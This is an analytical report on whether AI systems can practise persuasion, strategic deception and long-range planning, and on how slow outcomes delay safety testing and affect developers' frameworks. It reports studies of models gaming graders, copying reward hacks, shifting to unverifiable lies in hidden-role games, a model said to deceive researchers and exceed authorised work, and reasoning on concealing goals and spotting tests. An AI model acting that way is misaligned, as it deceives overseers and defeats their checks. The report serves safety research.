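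The election result is also hard to interpret. If AI advertisements moved voters one point towards the Republicans while everything else moved them five points the other way, analysts would see only a four-point swing to the Democrats. Viewers also can't question or argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the midterms mostly tested something other than the conversational skill that the studies measured. OpenAI's reports can cover only the operations that the company caught, so they may leave out successful ones that nobody has noticed.

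The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence that an effect is absent, because they designed it to detect one. The top of their 95% interval is 0.069 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so a large effect is unlikely in the setting they studied. But they told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions rather than training it to persuade. A company that trained its chatbot to persuade or let it push harder might have a larger effect, though users would also be more likely to notice.

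None of this evidence is about persuading a few people who make important decisions. An official or engineer who consults an AI system all day already gives it their attention, and changing one of their decisions could matter more than changing 10,000 votes. This kind of persuasion is also hard to practise, because there are few such people and a clumsy attempt may make them wary.

Elections give a persuader very little practice. One that learned only from the results of American national elections would get five rounds in a decade, each with different candidates and issues. Ballots are secret, so it couldn't find out how anyone had voted except by asking. Within one election, a campaign can send different messages to randomly chosen groups and survey them afterwards, but these surveys again measure what people say they think.

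### Practising on simulated listeners

Developers can avoid recruiting people by having one language model practise on another. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model this way:

1. A second model plays the listener, with a hidden personality. One listener resents pressure, for example, and another sees its opinion as part of who it is. If the persuader keeps repeating a tactic without progress, the listener becomes permanently resistant to it.
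2. The persuader talks to the listener for up to six turns, trying to get it to agree to a proposal.
3. After each turn, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The persuader never sees the answers.
4. The persuader earns a small reward if the answers have become more favourable, and a larger one at the end if the listener agrees.
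5. The training algorithm compares four conversations about the same situation and favours what worked best.

The reward for a single turn is

reward = (*B* now − *B* one turn earlier) ÷ 2

where *B* is the average, over the three questions, of the probability that the listener would say yes minus the probability that it would say no. If *B* rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the turn earns 0.3. The persuader therefore finds out which turn helped, whereas the final decision would tell it only whether the whole conversation worked.

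The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of new situations, compared with 25.8% for the best ordinary model and 35.8% for a version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of those rewards, the model learned to make listeners receptive at the expense of winning their full agreement. Listeners felt just as receptive as before, but the model won full agreement at most 30% of the time.

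The model also won full agreement from two listeners it had never practised on, both language models, in 75% and 45% of cases. Liu and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the skill carries over to people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) likewise found that training a small model against one simulated listener made it better at persuading others. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

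Simulated listeners differ from people in ways that could matter. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models come fairly close to changing their beliefs as the laws of probability require. People often hold on to what they already think. One simple description of this habit is

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief that the evidence supports

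where χ measures stubbornness. If someone thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, the evidence supports 80% and χ is 0.5, they move only to 65%. Cheng and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of listeners with different habits of this kind, using evidence from historical London trials. The models then changed listeners' beliefs by 2.5–12% more than models trained only on perfectly rational listeners. The improvement held even against GPT-5-mini, but that is one more language model.

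Persuading several models is weak evidence of being able to persuade people, because models trained on similar text may share weaknesses that people don't have. Simulated listeners also read every message, so practising on them can't teach a persuader how to get a busy voter to reply.

The reward model from the 2025 experiments is more encouraging for a developer. It is in effect a simulated listener built from real people's reactions, and it made open models more persuasive to new people. A similar model that predicts people's opinions ten months after a conversation would need tens of thousands of conversations with follow-ups at that point. The largest such follow-up described here reached 2,782 people.

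A developer hardly needs a simulator to measure how opinions change right after a chat. Liu and colleagues' persuader reached its best result after 60 rounds of 64 conversations, or 3,840 conversations. At nine minutes each, that many conversations with real people would take 576 hours. Real people's reactions are noisier than simulated ones, so the developer would probably need many more conversations, but could afford even ten times as many.

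### Ratings from millions of users

Companies with popular chatbots also get feedback from people they don't have to recruit. ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in spring 2025 the service had about 500 million users a week. If one in a thousand rated one reply each week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings a week, about nine times the number of conversations used to train the persuasion reward model.

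In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had learned partly from such ratings. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had limited flattery, and that users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

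A rating measures how someone felt about a reply a few seconds after reading it. A user may enjoy hearing that quitting a job is a brilliant idea, give the reply a thumbs-up, and regret quitting three months later. More ratings would make the measurement more precise, but they would still leave out the regret.

Ratings like these train a model to please people, which isn't the same as changing their minds, and may even discourage open persuasion. In the basic-income experiment, users of the quietly persuasive chatbot found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also compared quietly and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, using an automated measure of user preference, and the quiet replies scored higher. Training on ratings might therefore push a persuasive chatbot towards methods that users are less likely to notice.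 Flattery could also make users trust the chatbot more, which might help it persuade them later.

To train a chatbot for lasting influence rather than approval, a company could change the chatbot's behaviour for a random group of users and check months later what they bought, whom they supported or whether they still held the opinion. The 240,000 people needed to compare two versions after ten months would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, but each comparison would still take ten months.

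## Strategic deception and long-term planning

Strategic deception takes longer than persuasion, which succeeds once the listener agrees. A deceiver may have to keep someone believing a falsehood for months while that person keeps learning things that could expose it.

If an AI agent that buys a company's supplies secretly favoured one supplier for six months, it would have to give the finance team figures that match the invoices, give the warehouse manager a reason that fits those figures, and notice when an auditor starts asking unusual questions. Safety researchers worry most about a similar case with much higher stakes, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers.

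### What counts as strategic deception

Most false statements by AI systems are not long-term strategic deception. If an agent misreads an invoice and reports the wrong total, it has made an error. If it calls a manager's plan excellent because similar replies earned high ratings in training, it is flattering the manager. If it says it checked the stock when it didn't, it has lied, but it doesn't have to keep up the lie unless somebody asks again.

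Researchers often blur these distinctions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, which found that 39% of the papers gave no formal definition of deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" hasn't been rigorous enough to support strong claims either way about current systems. It compares this work to attempts to teach apes language, which generated great excitement but failed partly because researchers hadn't agreed on what would count as evidence.

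A sustained deception takes at least four abilities, and a model can practise some of them much faster than others.

| Part | Possible quick practice | What that practice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling what others believe | Games in which a program knows every player's secret | People whose aims and knowledge nobody has written down |
| Keeping a story consistent | Checking new statements against old ones | Evidence the deceiver doesn't know exists |
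| Choosing when to mislead | Games, and tasks with a fallible grader | The lasting cost of losing someone's trust |
| Sustaining a plan for months | Very little | People who investigate, compare notes and hide their suspicions |

Keeping a deception consistent is probably the easiest part for a computer. If an agent tells different things to five people, there are ten pairs who might compare what they were told, and with 50 people there are 1,225. A person would soon lose track, but a program can store every statement and search for contradictions in seconds. However, it can't check its statements against records it has never seen, such as a delivery record.

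### How a model learns from games with hidden roles

In the party game Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves kill someone each night, and each day everyone talks and then votes on whom to execute. The werewolves have to lie about who they are, and the villagers have to catch them. A program can score the result without judging anything the players said.

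He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model on Werewolf and two similar games:

1. The model first learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in games they had won.
2. It then took one seat in a new game. Frozen copies of itself played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team.
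3. The model played each starting position eight times. Every game ended in a positive reward for a win or a negative one for a loss.
4. The training algorithm compared the eight results and favoured what the model had said and done in the better ones.

Each round used 36 starting positions, or 288 games. The main run lasted 180 rounds, for a total of almost 52,000 complete games, far more than a person would play in a lifetime. The model's win rate on the three practised games rose from 57% after imitation to 81%. On three hidden-role games it had never practised, its win rate rose from 40% to 54%, but a second run of the same training ended at 38%, slightly below the starting rate.

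The result looks different when the two sides are separated. These win rates cover all six games.

| Task and opponent | After imitation only | After 180 rounds of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players, familiar opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden players, new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, familiar opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

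The model became much better at deceiving the opponent it had trained against, but no better at deceiving a different one. Its skill at catching deceivers carried over almost completely. This may be because a deceiver has to know what a particular opponent will believe, while a detective can rely on public evidence, such as who voted for whom, that means much the same whoever is playing.

Practice also changed how the model deceived. It told fewer lies that the game's record could disprove and more often accused players it knew to be innocent, which the record couldn't refute. A similar change appeared in a test outside the games, where an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After the longest training, the model told outright lies in 31% of conversations, down from 47%, but it concealed things or gave evasive answers in 45%, up from 27%. It was truthful about as often as before. The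 shift toward deception that is hard to check therefore carried over to a new kind of task, even though the model's gains in staying hidden didn't carry over to a new opponent.

More practice then made the model worse at new games. After 240 rounds, it was winning slightly more of the practised games but only 45% of the new ones. In one unfamiliar game, its wins as a spy fell from 52 out of 60 to 27. He and his colleagues describe this as ordinary overfitting, so ten times as many games against the same opponent would probably not have helped, though more varied opponents might have.

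### Rewarding the parts instead of the win

In social deduction games, the final result is a poor guide to which statements mattered, because a player can lie well and still lose, or lie clumsily and get away with it because someone else made a mistake. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2026) found that rewarding only the final result didn't reliably teach models to play well. In Werewolf, the average score rose to about 0.88 during training, then fell back to about 0.38. He et al. had more success with the same kind of reward, perhaps because their model had first imitated winning players, but the two teams also used different models and opponents.

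Zhang and colleagues did better by rewarding two parts of the skill separately. The first was reading other players. The model privately wrote down whom it suspected, and the program, which knew the roles, scored the guess immediately. In the game Avalon, one model's accuracy at identifying each player's team rose from about 55% to 78%.

The second was influence. Before a vote, the other players voted once without hearing the model's message and once after hearing it, so the program could measure the message's effect. All five models tested improved at this by 11 to 21 percentage points. This feedback is almost impossible to get from people, because a committee that has heard a speech can't vote again as if it hadn't.

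Steering votes was harder to learn in a deceptive role, where the model played an ally of the werewolf and tried to get an innocent player executed. After training, one model steered other players' votes to its chosen victim 29 percentage points more often, and another only 2 points more often. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded reading and influence together and trained every player on the villagers' side, the villagers' win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In a larger version of the game, the trained villagers beat nine different models, winning 72–96% of their games. Trained werewolves had no such test, so the best evidence that skill carries over comes, again, from players who try to catch liars.

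Models also have to learn when lying is worth it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined 1,100 games of *Among Us*, another hidden-role game, and found that AI players mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than lying outright. They did so more under pressure from other players, but it rarely helped them win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had models bid against one another for work. Telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more without making them more successful. In one comparison, strong models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they permitted it.

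### Cicero and the promise to England

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate privately and then all move at once. Nothing makes them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy online against people at about the level of a strong human player. Cicero learned how to write messages by training on records of human games, and it improved its choice of moves partly by playing fast practice games against itself.

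*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts a betrayal from one of Cicero's games. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had made the plan with Germany first, so a change of mind can't explain its promise to England.

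Meta had built in safeguards against this sort of behaviour. Cicero based each message on its estimate of the moves that it and the other player were most likely to make on that turn and several later ones. Even so, it misled England in a way that depended on what England believed, what Germany wanted and when the attack would come. Those are three of the four parts of strategic deception, though Cicero only had to sustain the plan for a few turns.

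### When nobody has written the rules

A Diplomacy player knows who the other players are, what moves they can make and what counts as winning, but the purchasing agent doesn't. The company might hire an auditor in the fourth month, the supplier might go bankrupt, or the warehouse manager might mention the odd prices to a friend in finance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in real social settings, participants' identities are often unclear, their aims change and they disagree about what counts as success.

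*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that agents built to deceive in games exploit trust in the same way as disinformation campaigns, and that published systems for both purposes share training methods. But similar training doesn't guarantee that the results will be similar. Practice made He and colleagues' model no better at deceiving a different language model under the same rules, and moving from a game to an office is a much bigger change than facing a new opponent.

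There is some evidence that models can deceive people within a game. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 system that played Werewolf by combining GPT-4 with a trained method of choosing actions. In games with both people and AI players, it won as often as people did in the werewolf role. But people playing Werewolf know that someone is lying, and they stop caring when the game ends. An employee who trusts the purchasing agent may be easier to fool at first, but their trust may be much harder to regain once they discover the deception.

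Developers could build richer simulations, with simulated auditors, emails and bank records, so that a model could practise with more varied people and evidence. These simulations would have the same weakness as simulated voters, because Reed's claim that nobody can record people's choices before they make them also applies to investigators.

### Graders that reward looking right

A model can also learn to mislead in ordinary training, without playing a game, because fooling the grader earns the same reward as doing the work.

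Suppose honest work on a hard task passes the grader 30% of the time and a convincing fake passes 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning will favour the fake if the model ever produces one. On an easy task, where honest work passes 95% of the time, it would favour honest work over the same fake. The incentive to mislead is therefore strongest on tasks that the model can't yet do and that the grader can't easily check.

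*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two small models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people approve of, usually with an automated imitation of the human judge. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Nobody told either model to mislead anyone. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

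After training, people approved of the question-answering model's answers 6–9 percentage points more often, depending on the reward used, and of the programs 14 points more often, but the answers and programs were barely more accurate. With one of the rewards, training raised the share of the question-answering model's wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%.

The model had learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people usually tried. Judges wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, and the training reward was designed to match this by using only the two simplest tests, so the model had thousands of chances to learn what a hurried judge would miss.

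For this kind of deception, feedback comes as fast as the grader can give it, so more computing power allows more practice. But these models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time. More important, each attempt ended with a single verdict. The judge didn't return later with a colleague and more questions, so training didn't reward the models for keeping a false story going.

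### Cheating that spreads by example

A model can pick up such habits while it is in use, even though its parameters don't change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

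Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work, marked as accepted or rejected. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

The effect varied a lot between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments were preregistered and had control groups, which answers some of the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*. However, they tested cheating rather than strategic deception, since the cheats were visible in the submitted code and no agent had to invent a cover story.

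OpenAI has since reported dishonesty in a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised work and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

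OpenAI had expected this model to be much better at working without help, so honesty doesn't automatically improve along with other skills. It isn't clear from the reports why the model's honesty got worse. Fallible graders are one plausible cause, but a model trained to finish long tasks might also misreport its actions for other reasons. A false report about a finished task may be only a single lie, and none of these accounts describes a deception that lasted for weeks.

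### The argument that nobody can rehearse a large deception

The most ambitious deceptions seem very hard to practise, for a reason that doesn't apply to code or even to cell cultures:

1. A large, sustained deception succeeds only if nobody uncovers it before the end.
2. If people do uncover it, they will probably retrain the system or shut it down, and they will watch its successors more closely.
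3. So the system can't fail, adjust and try the same thing again.
4. It would have to succeed the first time, using skills it had learned elsewhere.

A deceiver with a 1% chance of giving itself away each week has a 59% chance of lasting a year. For a 90% chance, the weekly risk has to be about 0.2%, and confirming by experience that the risk was that low would take about 1,500 weeks, or 29 years, without a failure. A deceiver could be that careful without having confirmed it. But the lack of rehearsal limits how sure it can be of success as well as how skilled it can become, and that uncertainty might deter a cautious system but not a reckless one.

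*Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on LessWrong, contrasts the idea that an AI system might act friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending with a 2016 argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argued that a system with limited resources could acquire human values much more easily than it could fake them, partly because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. In Goertzel's scenario, sometimes called a "sordid stumble", an ill-intentioned system gives itself away early, while people can still respond.

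But waiting for an opportunity may not take many lies. A system that behaves exactly as an honest one would has no false invoices or other lies to keep consistent. It only has to conceal its goal and recognise when acting on it would work. This is still difficult, because further training might change the goal first, and an apparent opportunity might be a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which suggests that this part of the skill is improving.

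### Learning from small successes, copies and history

*On first critical tries in AI alignment*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, considers the same problem for human developers. It argues that people do sometimes get complex things right the first time, in reply to the concern that developers must make a powerful AI system safe on the first critical try because a failure could leave nobody able to correct it. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough from safer situations that were similar in the ways that mattered. A deceptive system could also try to learn from safer situations of this kind.

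A model would have plenty of small situations to learn from. It can learn from games to guess what others believe, and from fallible graders which false claims survive a quick check. As with the combination lock described earlier, practising the parts separately removes most of the delay if the parts are separable, which is doubtful for strategic deception. A lie that gets past a judge in three minutes may be the kind an auditor would find given three weeks, so success against weak scrutiny could teach the wrong habits.

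Copies could also pool what they learn. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) reports that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, compiled written lessons about deception from its own games, and warns that the same method could work outside games. Vaid's results suggest that written lessons are weaker than direct experience. Agents were given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents received only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

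Using many copies also makes discovery more likely. If 100 copies each try a small deception with a 1% chance of exposure, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets caught. Because the copies share the same parameters, people who catch one have good reason to suspect the rest. Unlike failed cell experiments, failed deceptions make people more wary of later attempts.

A model has also read about many past deceptions, and it can learn from them without repeating the years they took. During the Second World War, for example, British intelligence took control of German spies in Britain and used them to send false reports for years. One double agent, Juan Pujol, invented a network of 27 informants. Historians have described in detail how the British kept these stories consistent and mixed true information with false.

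Unlike most deceivers, however, the British were decoding their target's messages, so they could often see within days whether the Germans had believed a report. An AI system would have similarly quick feedback if it could read its investigators' messages. Otherwise, it would have to guess whether they believed it. The historical record is also biased, because it leaves out any deceptions that nobody ever discovered.

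*Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which each AI player has a goal, some have private information, and none are told to deceive. Every model tested deceived other players, at rates ranging from 6% to 100% and averaging 73%. The paper suggests that human writing plausibly teaches models how deception works and that reinforcement learning may then encourage it where it is rewarded. Deceiving other players during one game still falls far short of deceiving a company for six months.

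### Companies and campaigns as practice for long plans

Long-term planning is useful for much more than deception, and developers have strong commercial reasons to teach it. Someone who starts a company may need five years to find out whether the plan was good, which leaves time for only two attempts in a decade. Political campaigns also give slow feedback. If AI systems learn to run companies or campaigns well, they will have learned a lot about following a plan for months, keeping track of many people and adapting when something goes wrong.

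Current measurements don't show how close this is, because METR measures how much human work a task contains rather than how long the task has to take. METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 1,000 hours, roughly six months of full-time work, in about 19 months. But an AI system could get through 1,000 hours of programming in a few days without ever having to wait for another person's decision. A plan to win over a hostile board of directors might contain only 50 hours of work and still take six months.

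A developer could run a thousand AI agents at once, each managing a small online shop for a year. This would give 1,000 final results, but only one round of feedback. Monthly profits would provide 12 rounds, but they are a proxy for long-term success, and an agent could raise them by buying cheaper goods that drive customers away the following year. The final result has the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in games, because it compresses thousands of decisions into one number. The researchers could give more detailed feedback because their program knew every player's secret role and could mark each guess, but a business has no equivalent set of correct answers.

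Even so, a company is much easier to learn from than a large deception. Its managers can ask openly for advice, test an idea in one town and study the published accounts of competitors that went bankrupt. Most of their failures lose money but don't make other people suspicious. A shopkeeper can see from the month's sales that customers are leaving, but a suspicious auditor may keep asking the usual questions while collecting evidence. The purchasing agent therefore can't tell from a quiet month whether the story is still believed.

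## Testing, warning and safeguards when outcomes arrive slowly

Slow outcomes delay safety testing as well as training. If cells take two weeks to grow, a safety researcher has to wait two weeks to find out whether a model's advice was good, just as a developer has to wait to train the model on the result.

A learner may need dozens of successive rounds of feedback, while an evaluator may need only one. But the evaluator also needs a comparison group large enough to rule out luck, and can't start until the model exists. By the time the results are in, the developer may have replaced the model.

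### Fifteen months to understand one trial

The laboratory trial with 153 beginners ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results six months later, in February 2026. Outsiders waited another nine months, until Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis in November, to learn that many participants had made mistakes before they started lab work.

Faster evaluations leave a smaller gap. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, but METR (2026) published them only on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. By then, METR had finished a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment. Tests of cyber skills can take only days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it had concluded "last night", based on a few days of testing and expert assessments, that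 it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

METR's estimate that time horizons on software tasks double every 3.6 months gives a rough idea of how much models can change during such waits:

growth during the wait = 2^(wait in months ÷ 3.6)

| Evaluation | Wait | Growth in software time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first cyber tests of Astra | A few days | About 2% |
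| METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, until publication | 47 days | About 35% |
| Biology trial, from its end to publication | 6 months | About 3-fold |
| Biology trial, from its end to the reanalysis | 15 months | About 18-fold |

Fifteen months is about four doublings of METR's figure, but that measure may fit biology badly because it comes from work on a computer, mostly with checkable answers. An 18-fold rise in the AI group's success rate would have taken it from 5% to over 90%. Before the reanalysis, forecasters expected only 7% in a 2026 repeat. Choosing the right pieces of DNA also has a checkable answer, so that part of the skill may have kept pace, but beginners' hands are no steadier than they were in 2025 and cells grow no faster.

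The laboratory work had taken eight weeks, and those 15 months went to analysis, writing and rereading notebooks, not to waiting for cells. Evaluators could probably shorten this a good deal, for example by giving developers early results in confidence. But early results could contain errors, since only the slower analysis corrected the count of workable DNA plans.

A trial can take longer than the gap between model releases, even if researchers analyse its results instantly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, so an eight-week trial that began with the first release would have ended after the second.

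### What the quick biology tests measure

Developers therefore rely heavily on tests that a model can finish in hours. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what such tests measure and how far their scores fall short of estimating real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence.

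*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, gives several reasons why a model's test scores may not reflect its real-world ability. High accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and developers can tune a model to a test without improving the skill the test is meant to measure. Some tests also contain accidental clues. For example, if most of the dangerous genetic sequences in a test are longer than the harmless ones, a model could score well by measuring length, without using any biology. The review recommends removing such clues and checking whether the scores hold up. Refusal rates are also a poor guide to risk. In one test that had language models write protein sequences, how often a model refused did little to predict how risky its sequences were.

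A test can also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the information a task gives about a model is

information = *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success. A task that the model solves 99% of the time is about 25 times less informative than one it solves half the time. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer tell evaluators much, and that recent gains are mostly on the hard tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would hide some of that progress.

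Test scores overstate the danger of a model that exploits accidental clues, but they may understate the danger of one that is too capable for the test to measure. Evaluators therefore can't correct for all these problems by lowering every score.

They can start the slow test early, however. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", which should warn the company if a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a skill doubles at a steady rate, the alert has to come at

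alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−wait ÷ doubling time)

At the software rate, a company that needs six months for a proper trial should begin when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. A company that needs 15 months should begin at about 6%, when the model may still have very little of the skill. Biology also has no agreed scale for measuring when a model has reached 6%.

### How safety frameworks treat slow skills

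Developers' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's framework, are more definite about skills that can be tested quickly than about those that take longer to test.

| Skill | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Three tiers of capability | A critical threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three tiers | A critical threshold, and a lower one for less severe harm |
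| Manipulation | No tiers | A critical threshold marked "exploratory" |
| Deception | Part of "loss of control", with mostly exploratory tiers | A lower threshold for stealth and awareness of its situation |

Biology has firm thresholds even though its decisive tests are slow. One reason is the severity of a biological attack, and another may be the large number of written tests.

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside cyber and biology in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for managing AI risks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it removed persuasion and said it would continue to track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion had failed. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products,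 and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole divided safety experts.

The last criterion, that a harm be sudden or permanent, seems a more likely explanation than measurement. Measurement can't be the whole explanation, since a researcher can measure a change of opinion in ten minutes. Manipulation of a population, however, would usually build up over months, and some of it would fade or respond to correction. A company that tracks only sudden or permanent harms will tend to leave out the skills whose effects take longest to observe, even when the total damage could be large.

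Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents because the European code lists it as a risk. OpenAI describes its approach as early-stage and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, because an operation's success depends on its audience and its access to them, which laboratory tests leave out. But monitoring finds an operation only after it has begun, and OpenAI can monitor only its own services. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its older Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level for cyber skills.

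Google went the other way. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's change, and the April 2026 version keeps it. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the company studies this with human participants:

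1. Researchers recruit people and measure their attitudes.
2. They assign each person at random to a model with explicit instructions to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison condition with no AI.
3. They measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and then explain the experiment.

This captures the quick part of persuasion and some immediate behaviour, but not what people believe or do months later.

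Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its cyber, biological or manipulation thresholds, but for different reasons. For biology, it stresses how hard some defences are to build. For manipulation, it argues against more expensive security, partly because harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself. The manipulation argument holds only if someone notices the harm while it is still small.

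Anthropic uses a proxy test in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a version of that model with reduced safety training was better at this than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Such a test can rank models within days, but it can't show whether the campaign would have persuaded anyone.

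### A biology threshold that keeps getting closer

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-2 therefore covers the slowest work in the field, where past experiments don't provide the answer.

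Anthropic has so far judged every model to be below CB-2, but with less confidence than before. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and held its view of Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also revised the threshold during this period, which makes it harder to compare models.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. Participants worked with the model on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours, and graders marked their reports. Three results stand out:

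- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it.
- No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first two results suggest that the model saves a lot of time, but both are estimates of what would have happened without it. The feasibility score is the most reassuring result, but it is also an opinion about written work. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

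Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision. But he complained that nobody had said how high the numbers would have to be to meet the threshold, and he doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

Some evidence supports his doubt. One-sentence hints from people who knew the answers were enough to correct GPT-6 Astra's judgement on five laboratory decisions. If poor judgement is what keeps models below CB-2, a modest change in training might therefore produce a sudden improvement. Testing this properly would require expert teams to carry out their plans in a laboratory, with and without AI, which would take months for each model.

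Evidence accumulates much faster for cyber skills than for biology. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in cyber skills, then confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. In biology, that uncertainty may last much longer. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out. This is the safer policy when tests are slow, but it can impose months of restrictions on a model that turns out not to need them.

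### Whether the world gives warning

If AI systems have to practise in the world, people should see some of that practice. A group learning to handle a dangerous organism, for example, has to buy materials, and some of its early attempts will fail. The arguments of Reed and of Narayanan and Kapoor therefore imply that people would get a good deal of warning and have time to respond.

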